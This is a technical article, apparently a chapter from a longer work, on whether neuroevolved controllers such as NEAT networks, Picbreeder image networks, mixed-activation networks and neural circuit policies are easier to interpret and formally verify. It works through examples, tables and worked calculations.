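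However, the list of repairs can itself be informative. In one cruise control run, the only correction ReachECO could make was to have the controller brake fully. The changed cells lie close to the boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, so an engineer can see where the original controller braked too late. The 39 changes in Car2D are harder to interpret because some are in places that the simulated runs almost never visited, and Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller was dangerous there or the enclosure was too loose.

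## Are evolved networks easier or harder to audit?

Most methods for making a controller easier to audit adjust only its weights. Evolution can also change its wiring, and can find controllers with only a few neurons, which are easier to read and verify. But evolution keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not a person can understand it, and some evolved systems are very hard to explain.

### How NEAT grows a network

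NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, dates from 2002 and evolves weights and wiring together. Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, describe each network by a list of its connections. An entry gives the two neurons that the connection joins, its weight, and whether it is switched on. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Create a population, typically of 150 networks, without any hidden neurons. Every input connects straight to the output with a random weight.
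2. Score each network on the task.
3. Sort the networks into species with similar wiring and weights, and divide each network's score by the size of its species.
4. Remove the worst networks and let the others reproduce. Species with higher total scores get more offspring.
5. Shift the weights of most offspring slightly. Occasionally add a connection between two unconnected neurons, or add a neuron.
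6. Go back to step 2.

NEAT always adds a new neuron in the middle of an existing connection. It switches the old connection off, gives the new neuron an incoming weight of 1, and reuses the old connection's weight as the outgoing weight. This keeps the change in behaviour small. For example, if an evolving controller for the cart computes u = −2x, adding a ReLU neuron changes it to u = −2 ReLU(x), which already matches the toy controller for every x up to 1.

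Two parents can also produce a child through crossover, but this can easily lose a neuron that both parents have. If two networks contain the same three hidden neurons in different orders, ABC and CBA, then joining the start of the second list to the end of the first can give CBC, which lacks neuron A. NEAT avoids this by numbering each connection when it first appears in the population. Descendants inherit the number, so crossover can match the connections that both parents share and take each from either parent at random. If only one parent has a connection, the child inherits it only when that parent is the fitter one.

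The numbers also show how closely two networks are related. For small networks, Stanley and Miikkulainen use the distance

(unmatched connections) + 0.4 × (average weight difference between matching connections)

If one network has connections 1 to 5 and 8, and another has 1 to 7, 9 and 10, then the five connections numbered 6 to 10 have no match. The distance is at least 5, which is above the threshold of 3, so the two networks usually belong to different species. A new neuron tends to lower a network's score at first, but networks compete mainly within their own species, so the weights of the new wiring have some generations to improve.

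NEAT's networks stay small without a penalty on size because they start small and additions tend to survive only if they help. NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average to learn to balance two poles on a cart from this minimal start, but 23,033 when Stanley and Miikkulainen started it from random wiring with up to ten hidden neurons. Some unnecessary neurons still survive. One hidden neuron is enough to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but NEAT's solutions had 2.35 on average, and only 22 of 100 runs found the smallest network.

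### A controller with one hidden neuron

NEAT produces small, irregular graphs. An input may connect both to a hidden neuron and directly to the output, and a neuron may connect to itself. On the two-pole task, NEAT's controllers had zero to four hidden neurons, while earlier methods with fixed wiring used ten.

In a harder version of the task, the controller receives the position of the cart and the angles of the poles but not their speeds, so it needs some memory to estimate how the poles are moving. All of NEAT's solutions had the same pattern of signs on the direct connections from inputs to output, and all had a loop from the output back to itself. In 90% of cases, this loop kept successive actions similar.

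One solution added a single hidden neuron with a connection to itself. According to Stanley and Miikkulainen, this neuron tracks how the difference between the two pole angles changes, and so detects whether the poles are falling towards each other or apart. The controller can use this instead of computing each pole's speed.

Few of the controllers discussed so far have such a short explanation, but an auditor can't tell from it which starting states the controller can handle. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested their solutions from 625 starting states and accepted any that kept the poles up from at least 200 of them. The average was 286, so a typical solution failed from more than half of the starting states.

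The example also does not show that evolution makes networks readable. An engineer could choose a network with one hidden neuron and train it by gradient descent, and it would be just as short. Separating the effect of evolution from the effect of size requires comparing networks of the same shape.

### The same skull in two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made such a comparison with networks that draw pictures. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and a variant of NEAT produced the next 15. Visitors could publish pictures they liked for others to breed from, and nobody had to aim for a particular image.

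Each picture comes from its own small network, which takes a pixel's position (x, y and the distance from the centre) and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for all its inputs. An observer can draw any hidden neuron's output the same way. This method would work for a controller with two inputs, such as one for MountainCar, but an ACAS Xu network has five, too many for a flat picture.

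Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and rewrote it as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then gave a network of this layered shape new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, for 100,000 steps. The two pictures look the same. The insides differ in several ways:

- *Patterns.* The evolved network builds the skull from just 24 distinct internal patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetric. It assembles the two halves separately from a patchwork of irregular patterns.
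- *Weights.* Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture without any such meaning.

The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained network, weights that change the size of the apple also alter the stem.

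Kumar and colleagues call the evolved kind of organisation a unified factored representation, and the trained kind a fractured entangled representation. Their main concern is how well a network can generalise and go on learning, but the distinction matters to an auditor too. Take two ways to compute an output that should be the same for x and −x:

u = w|x|

u = w₁ ReLU(x) + w₂ ReLU(−x)

The first formula is symmetric for any w because it uses only the absolute value of x. The second is symmetric only if training makes w₁ and w₂ equal. Suppose a car should brake equally hard for obstacles at the same angle on the left and right. If the network uses only the absolute value of the angle, an auditor can prove this property for every input by reading the wiring. If the network handles the two sides separately, the auditor has to run a verifier. The verifier will need a tolerance, because trained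 weights rarely match exactly and the property will probably be slightly false.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the layered network was disorderly because its mix of activation functions, such as sine and the Gaussian, interfered with gradient descent. Networks with only ReLU neurons were also disorderly inside, with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out at the end. The researchers also tested whether the trained network was orderly in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. The most important combinations, found by a standard statistical method, looked only slightly more orderly. Changing weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on how neurons are combined, still distorted the trained skull and left the evolved one coherent.

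### Was it evolution, or the people choosing?

Three pictures are limited evidence for a general claim, and Kumar and colleagues judged the patterns by eye. They also chose which weight changes to print, though they say they tried to show both networks at their best and kept the selection representative. They published the complete set.

A more serious problem for controllers is that Picbreeder had no fixed goal. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, then something like a face, and later the skull. Each step built on the existing order. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards finished Picbreeder images without human selection. Those networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the open-ended search may matter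 more than NEAT, and they expect evolution towards a single fixed objective to cause disorder too.

Engineers usually evolve a controller towards this kind of objective, for example the number of time steps the poles stay up. So although the skull shows that two networks with the same behaviour can differ greatly in readability, it gives little reason to expect an evolved controller to be the readable one.

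*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reruns Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the visitors, which could in principle help to separate the two causes. However, its stated aim is to reproduce the conditions of the original site, not the quality of the networks' internal organisation.

Other follow-up work suggests that gradient descent can find orderly networks with some help. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved wiring and retrained the remaining weights. With suitable settings, some of the order returned, including a tendency towards left-right symmetry. (Kumar and colleagues had trained the skull's original wiring, before its conversion to layers, and all three attempts got stuck.)

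Do and colleagues then tried to find good wiring without evolution. They trained a layered network, removed one neuron from each pair in the same layer whose patterns were nearly identical, retrained the rest, and repeated the process. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetric.

Order was measured by changing each non-zero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Networks pruned by three standard methods to the same number of weights scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while networks pruned by similarity always scored above zero. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture. The measure is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes. Still, the comparison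 suggests that order depends more on which connections remain than on how many.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose team includes two of the researchers behind the skull study, left the wiring alone and changed the training objective. They add a second network that compresses each neuron's pattern into two numbers and tries to rebuild the pattern from them. The drawing network then minimises

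(error in the picture) + λ × (error in the rebuilt patterns)

where λ sets the importance of regularity. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so training favours them. Rescaling every pattern to the same average and spread stops the drawing network from cheating by making its patterns faint.

On the butterfly, this produced more symmetric neurons than ordinary training. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. This version also needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which is feasible for the 65,536 pixels of a picture but not for the continuous states of a machine. A second version avoids this problem by compressing the activity of a whole layer for one input at a time. Sheppard and colleagues applied these methods only to the butterfly and to a language-style network that learns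 modular division, so neither has been tested for whether it makes controllers easier to read.

### Making connections costly

Evolution towards a fixed objective can also favour orderly networks if the objective penalises connections. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. Networks selected for performance alone were mostly tangled. When selection also penalised connections, the networks became significantly more modular, and many handled the left and right sides in separate parts.

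Modules would help a verifier as well as a reader. Suppose a controller computes

u = f(x₁) + g(x₂)

where f and g have ten ReLU neurons each and the two inputs vary independently. The lowest value of u is then the lowest value of f plus the lowest value of g. A verifier can treat the two parts separately, which means at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 activation patterns. If all 20 neurons depended on both inputs, there could be as many as 2²⁰, or about a million.

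This approach suits a retina task with two natural halves, but it may not divide a controller as neatly if every action depends on every sensor. Penalizing connections resembles the weight penalty that made image classifiers sparser and faster to verify, but evolution can penalize a connection's existence directly because it doesn't need a derivative.

### What evolution exploits

The case against evolved controllers starts from the same freedom, because evolution uses anything that raises the score, including effects the designer never considered. On the harder pole-balancing task, a controller can keep the poles up without computing their speeds by jerking the cart rapidly back and forth. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore used a score that earlier researchers had introduced to penalise this oscillation.

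Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, is a more extreme example. He evolved the configuration of a small corner of an FPGA to distinguish two tones, scoring each candidate on the real chip. The circuit had no clock to keep its parts in step. The final version worked, but it relied on some cells with no wired path to the output. When Thompson fixed the state of these cells, the circuit performed worse, so they must have influenced it through some physical effect absent from the circuit diagram. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to its location on the chip.

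An auditor with a complete circuit diagram would have missed part of the mechanism. This is less of a risk for a neural network on a digital computer, because its program specifies every operation that affects the output. But a controller evolved in simulation can exploit errors in the model of the plant, and if a verifier uses the same model, its proof will include the same errors. Reinforcement learning can also exploit a faulty simulator, so switching to it doesn't remove the problem.

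A network of a few recurrent neurons can require a long analysis, even when every part of it is open to inspection. Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) examines a simulated agent that moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its evolved controller has 14 neurons. Their activity changes continuously and depends on what happened earlier, so the current sensor readings alone don't determine the action.

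Beer had to analyse the neurons, the agent's body and the falling object as one dynamical system. The agent first centres itself under the object and then scans it from side to side. The decision emerges during this movement, and no single neuron labels the object as a circle or a diamond.

The difficulty here probably comes more from recurrence and feedback than from evolution. A recurrent network of the same size trained by gradient descent would pose the same problem. NEAT's pole balancer is also recurrent, but it has only one hidden neuron, and its memory serves a simple function. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation will take, unless the feedback loops are counted too.

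### Putting an evolved network into a verifier

None of the verification experiments described so far compares evolved controllers with trained ones, but how verifiers work suggests what would make an evolved network easier or harder to verify.

Many verifiers expect a network in layers, and an evolved graph with skip connections isn't in that form. Layerization converts it. Kumar and colleagues used the conversion to make their networks trainable (Büdenbender had described it in 2021, and they reinvented it independently), but it is equally useful for verification. It has four steps:

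1. Sort the neurons so that each comes after everything it depends on, and put neurons that can run at the same time in one layer.
2. For each value, find the last layer that needs it.
3. Until then, copy the value from layer to layer with "identity" neurons, which output their input unchanged.
4. Fill in the original weights, and set all the other weights to zero.

Take a small evolved controller with a skip connection from x to the output:

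h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − y)

u = h₂ − 2x

Layerization turns it into this:

| Layer | New values | Copied values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | h₁ = ReLU(x) | x, y |
| Second | h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − y) | x |
| Output | u = h₂ − 2x | none |

The layered network's three extra neurons are linear, so a verifier doesn't need to approximate them or split on them. If a tool accepts only ReLU neurons, the network can copy x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but this adds two unstable neurons whenever x can be either positive or negative. If x is never below −1, the network can instead copy it as ReLU(x + 1) − 1, which adds one neuron that is always on.

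The layered version computes the same function as the original, so a proof about the layered version also holds for the original. Deploying the layered version avoids any rounding differences between the verified network and the deployed one. Tools that work on general computation graphs may not need the conversion.

Networks with loops need another step, because a neuron that feeds itself depends on its own output, so the ordering in step 1 doesn't exist. The auditor can cut each loop and treat the value from the previous time step as an extra input. In a closed-loop analysis, that value becomes part of the state. The cart with two poles has six state variables, and the controller with one hidden neuron adds two more, one for the hidden neuron's loop and one for the output's.

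Small size should help most with open-loop properties. For a feedforward controller with four ReLU neurons, at most 16 small linear programs settle any linear property. NEAT's original networks use a steep sigmoid instead, which rules out this exact method but still leaves very few curves to enclose. (Hagg, Mensing and Asteroth (2017), in *Evolving Parsimonious Networks by Mixing Activation Functions*, extended NEAT to choose each neuron's activation function as well.)

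A tiny network doesn't make closed-loop properties easy to verify, because imprecision comes from the plant and the number of steps as well as from the controller. Stanley and Miikkulainen required a successful controller to balance the poles for 100,000 time steps, or about 30 minutes of simulated time. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, CORA had to shrink the set of starting states even for 500 steps of balancing a single pole. A proof for the two-pole cart would probably need a certificate that covers unlimited time.

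Larger evolved networks lose the auditing advantage of being small. Selection could in principle favour the finely tuned weights that produce many linear pieces, if those weights raised the score.

An evolutionary algorithm could equally favour networks that are easy to verify. Because it needs only a score, an engineer could subtract points for every unstable neuron, or for every property that a verifier fails to prove. This would require running the verifier on each candidate. NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations on average for the harder pole-balancing task, so at three seconds per run, the checks would take about 28 hours on one machine.

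## Does mixing activation functions or neuron types help or hinder an audit?

Evolution needs no derivatives, so it can change a neuron's activation function as easily as it changes a weight. This produces heterogeneous networks, whose neurons don't all compute the same function. They are attractive mainly because they can be smaller. Hagg and colleagues point out that one Gaussian neuron can produce a bell-shaped curve, while doing so with sigmoids takes two neurons, one for the rise and one for the fall. Conversely, approximating one sigmoid takes four Gaussians. A controller that needs both shapes can therefore use just two neurons if the network can mix both neuron types.

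If mixing activation functions makes a network smaller, an auditor has less to read, but each function needs its own bounding lines and its own rule for splitting. Once someone has worked these out for a function, they can be reused, and verifiers can already handle networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid and sine, as in the power grid benchmark ml4acopf. However, a mixed network still has the difficulties of every function in it. For example, if a network contains a sigmoid neuron and a step neuron (which outputs 0 for negative sums and 1 otherwise), a verifier has to handle both a curve and a jump.

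*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a method that doesn't need a separate analysis for each activation function. It uses a Lipschitz constant for the whole closed loop, which limits how fast the result of a run can change with the starting state. Suppose the constant is 2, and a cart that starts at x = 1 stays at least 0.5 from a wall. Then the cart can't hit the wall from any start less than 0.25 from x = 1, and enough checks of this kind cover every starting state. This works for any mix of ReLU, sigmoid and Gaussian neurons, but a step neuron has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps.

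### How much smaller are mixed networks?

Hagg and colleagues let their version of NEAT choose between step, ReLU, sigmoid and Gaussian for each neuron. They compared the results with networks that use one function throughout, on three sets of data:

- *Cholesterol:* estimate three cholesterol levels from 21 measurements of a blood sample.
- *Engine:* estimate torque and emissions from fuel rate and speed.
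- *Cancer:* classify a tumour as benign or malignant from nine indicators.

The table gives medians over 50 runs. The last column is for whichever single function had the lowest error.

| Task | Mixed: nodes / connections | Uniform: nodes / connections | Mixed: error | Best uniform: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cholesterol | 32 / 124 | 51 / 225 | 0.0197 | 0.0163 |
| Engine | 10 / 35 | 16 / 170 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |
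| Cancer | 20 / 116 | 29 / 197 | 0.0366 | 0.0294 |

The mixed networks had about a third fewer nodes, and on the engine data they had 79% fewer connections. On the other two tasks, all-sigmoid networks were more accurate, so part of the reduction in size may have lowered accuracy. One of the best engine networks also had a convenient structure for an audit. Two of its hidden neurons served both outputs, and the rest formed two separate groups, one for each output.

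Claret, O'Neill and colleagues tested 18 activation functions in *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026). They used NEAT to evolve a small network that generates a larger one. The small network takes the positions of two neurons in the larger network and returns the weight between them, and an extra output can set each neuron's activation function. Their main task was parity, in which the network must output 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

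They first gave every neuron the same function and ran evolution 30 times per function on four-bit parity. Sine succeeded every time, after 2.9 generations on average. Nine functions that they class as monotonic, including tanh, sigmoid and ReLU, never succeeded. But this gap depends on the wiring and the training method. The table shows the share of successful runs, with a dash where they report no test:

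| Function | Evolution, no loops (4 bits) | Evolution, with loops (4 bits) | Gradient descent (4 bits) | Gradient descent (8 bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Softplus (a smooth ReLU) | 0% | 90% | – | – |
| Sigmoid | 0% | 70% | – | – |
| Tanh | 0% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
| ReLU | 0% | 3.3% | – | – |

Loops closed most of the gap for softplus and sigmoid but hardly helped tanh or ReLU. Under gradient descent, sine and tanh did equally well up to five bits, and from six bits the order reversed. Claret and colleagues explain that the usual random weights keep a sine neuron's input near zero, where sine is almost a straight line, and that small training steps don't move it away. Evolution tries larger weights from the start. An auditor may therefore find different functions in controllers trained for the same task by different methods.

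The parity experiment doesn't show that sine makes evolved networks smaller. One oscillating neuron is enough to compute parity, but the evolved sine networks had a median of 15 hidden neurons, compared with 10 in the best tanh networks from the failed runs. Mixing functions wasn't always an advantage. When the task was to separate concentric circles, evolution succeeded in 66.7% of runs when it could choose each neuron's function from a list of six, and in every run of a separate test with sine alone. When the task was to approximate a smooth curve, every run succeeded with each of the 18 functions.

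Neither study included a control task, and neither measured how long the networks take to verify or how well a person can understand them.

### One cosine neuron or eight thresholds

Parity is a good example of why a smaller network may not be simpler to verify. Claret and colleagues give two ways to compute it. Let s be the sum of the n inputs. A single cosine neuron is enough:

y = ½(1 − cos(πs))

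because cos(πs) is 1 when s is even and −1 when it is odd. The other network has n threshold neurons, where hᵢ is 1 if s ≥ i and 0 otherwise:

y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + …

For s = 3, the first three neurons are on, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

Now suppose, as an illustration rather than an experimental finding, there are eight inputs that can each take any value from 0 to 1, as a sensor reading might. Their sum s runs from 0 to 8, and the cosine turns at every whole number, so it has eight rising or falling pieces. No pair of lines bounds it usefully over the full range, so a verifier has to split the range into roughly those pieces. The eight threshold neurons have 256 conceivable on/off patterns, but only nine occur, because a neuron can't be on unless all those with lower thresholds are on too.

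| | Cosine network | Threshold network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden neurons | 1 | 8 |
| Cases for a verifier | 8 | 9 |
| Output within a case | curved | constant |

The smaller network has about the same number of cases, and each is harder because it still needs a relaxation. However, a verifier that doesn't account for the link between the thresholds could waste time on some of the other 247 patterns, which can't happen with a single neuron.

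The cosine network does better on a different property. If sensor errors move s from 1 to anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, its output stays above 0.97. The output of the threshold network drops to 0 as soon as s falls below 1. (Lowering every threshold by a half would fix this.)

### A car steered by 19 neurons

Neurons can also differ in more than their activation function. In a neural circuit policy, each neuron has a state that changes continuously over time, as in models of living nerve cells. *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network, used to keep a car in its lane. It has 19 control neurons and 253 synapses (connections), and it turns 32 features of the camera image into a steering command. Its sparse wiring imitates the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

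Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, give the equation for the neurons. For a single one with state x, it is

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

where τ and A are constants, and f depends on the inputs and on the states of the neurons. Take f to be positive. The neuron is then subject to two pulls, one towards 0 at the rate 1/τ and one towards A at the rate f. With τ = 1 second and f = 0, the state decays to 0 with a time constant of one second. If a strong input raises f to 4, the equation becomes dx/dt = −5x + 4A, so the state settles at 0.8A with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. The input changes how fast the neuron reacts as well as where it settles. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, calls these "liquid time-constant" networks for this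 reason.

The word "auditable" in Lechner and colleagues' title refers to inspection. They plotted each neuron's output and time constant during a drive. In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hasani says the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

An earlier paper spells out a procedure for assigning such roles. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, took the circuit that makes the worm retreat from a tap, with 11 neurons and 28 synapses, and kept its wiring. They found new parameters by random search, which alters the parameters slightly and keeps the change if the score improves. The circuit learned to park a small rover from four inputs: a start signal, two position coordinates and the heading. To find a neuron's role, they proceed as follows:

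1. Plot the neuron's activity against that of a motor neuron, such as the one for turning right, over a whole run.
2. Measure the slope between each pair of successive points.
3. Label the neuron a positive contributor if upward slopes dominate, a negative one if downward slopes dominate, and otherwise one that switches between phases.

For right turns, this gave three positive contributors, three negative ones and some that switched. (The printed rule has a slip. It calls a neuron positive if the upward slopes number more than half the downward ones, and negative in the reverse case. Every neuron with any slope at all passes one of those tests, so none could get the third label.)

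These labels describe correlation during one run. A neuron that follows the motor neuron without influencing it would also count as a positive contributor. To test for influence, an auditor would have to change the labelled neuron's activity and see whether the rover turns differently.

The larger problem for the car is that its 32 features come from a convolutional network, the standard type for images, which computes them from the camera picture. The team trained this network together with the 19 neurons. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, and the 253 synapses would account for only about 2,500 of them even at ten parameters each. An auditor who understood all 19 neurons would know how the features determine the steering, but not what the features respond to. If the convolutional network mistook a shadow for the edge of the road, the fault would lie outside the part that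 is easy to read. The rover doesn't have this problem, because its inputs are already named quantities.

### Measuring how readable a small controller is

Wang and colleagues tried to replace the impression that such networks are readable with a measurement. They did this for each controller in four steps:

1. Run the controller, and record the state of the system and the output of every neuron under study.
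2. For each neuron, train a decision tree to predict the neuron's output from the state.
3. Read each path through the tree as a rule that links a situation to a level of activity.
4. Count the rules per neuron and the tests per rule.

They compared six types of network with similar numbers of neurons, on a pendulum, on HalfCheetah and on lane-following in a driving simulator. GRU and LSTM are common recurrent networks. ODE-RNN and CfC work in continuous time, like neural circuit policies. The table shows the average number of rules per neuron:

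| Network | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 5.00 | 5.66 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 4.90 | 5.78 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 4.75 | 5.62 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 4.90 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 4.70 | 5.94 | 5.50 |
| Neural circuit policy | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.12 |

Neural circuit policies needed the fewest rules on the first two tasks, but the GRU needed slightly fewer in driving. Wang and colleagues also measured how much more the best-matching neuron reveals about a rule than the second-best one. A large gap means a rule belongs mainly to one neuron. Neural circuit policies had the largest gap on all three tasks. In driving it was 0.39, twice the next largest.

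Some of the rules made sense to the researchers. In the HalfCheetah controller, one neuron followed the phases of the gait. Another was most active when the body was about to trip or flip forwards. Wang and colleagues suggest watching neurons like this one to detect failures. An engineer could watch them without understanding the rest of the network.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers examined only the command neurons in the neural circuit policies, but the whole recurrent state in the recurrent networks, so the neurons they compared may have served different functions. The networks also differ in wiring and neuron type. ODE-RNN and CfC, which are also continuous-time networks, needed about as many rules as the conventional networks, or more, so sparse wiring may matter more than neuron type. Hasani and Daniela Rus, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to develop neural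 circuit policies.

The number of rules is also only a proxy for how easy the trees are to understand. Wang and colleagues chose it because an earlier study found that people take longer over larger explanations and like them less. They didn't test whether people could use these trees to predict what a controller would do. Each tree uses the state at a single moment, although the recurrent networks have memory, and it can use only the state variables that the researchers chose. In driving, those included the car's heading error and its distance from the lane centre, so a neuron that reacted to shadows would be described by a rule about other variables.

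### Proofs for neurons that run in continuous time

The evidence that the car's network copes with noise comes from tests on disturbed camera images, not from proofs. In related verification work, *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) analyzes networks that contain differential equations. Hasani and colleagues also cite a 2016 analysis of the reachable states of the tap circuit, which treats the circuit as a model of the worm. The controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition are feedforward, so its results don't show how well current tools would handle a neural circuit policy.

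These tools usually rely on the controller having no memory. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes a method that bounds the action with CROWN at the start of each control interval, holds it constant, and tracks the plant's state with Taylor models until the next interval. A liquid neuron keeps changing during the interval and carries its state into the next one, so a verifier has to track it along with the plant. The parking rover has three state variables, and its 11 neurons could bring the total to 14, compared with 12 for the quadrotor, which was already hard to verify.

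Counting neurons also underestimates the work. In the 2018 model, every chemical synapse has its own sigmoid, which the equation multiplies by a term containing the receiving neuron's state. If the synapses in the car's network work the same way, a verifier would have to enclose up to 253 sigmoids and as many products, not just 19 curves.

If A is positive, a state that starts between 0 and A stays in that range whatever the inputs do. At x = 0 the rate of change is f·A, which can't be negative, and at x = A it is −A/τ, which can't be positive. A verifier can use this bound to stop its enclosure of the neuron's state from growing, although the enclosure of the car's position may still grow.

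The proof must also match the program that runs on the machine. A computer can't follow the differential equation exactly, so Hasani and colleagues advance it in fixed time steps. One such scheme, with step length Δ, computes the next state as

x′ = (x + Δ·f·A) / (1 + Δ·(1/τ + f))

With τ = 1, f = 4, A = 1 and a step of 0.1 seconds from x = 0, this gives 0.267, whereas the exact solution is 0.315. A proof about the differential equation wouldn't cover a controller that computes 0.267. An auditor can instead verify the step formula, which turns the network into an ordinary recurrent one with sigmoids, products and a division. *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) introduced CfC networks, which avoid the mismatch by computing the state at any time directly from a formula, so there is no solver error for the proof to cover.
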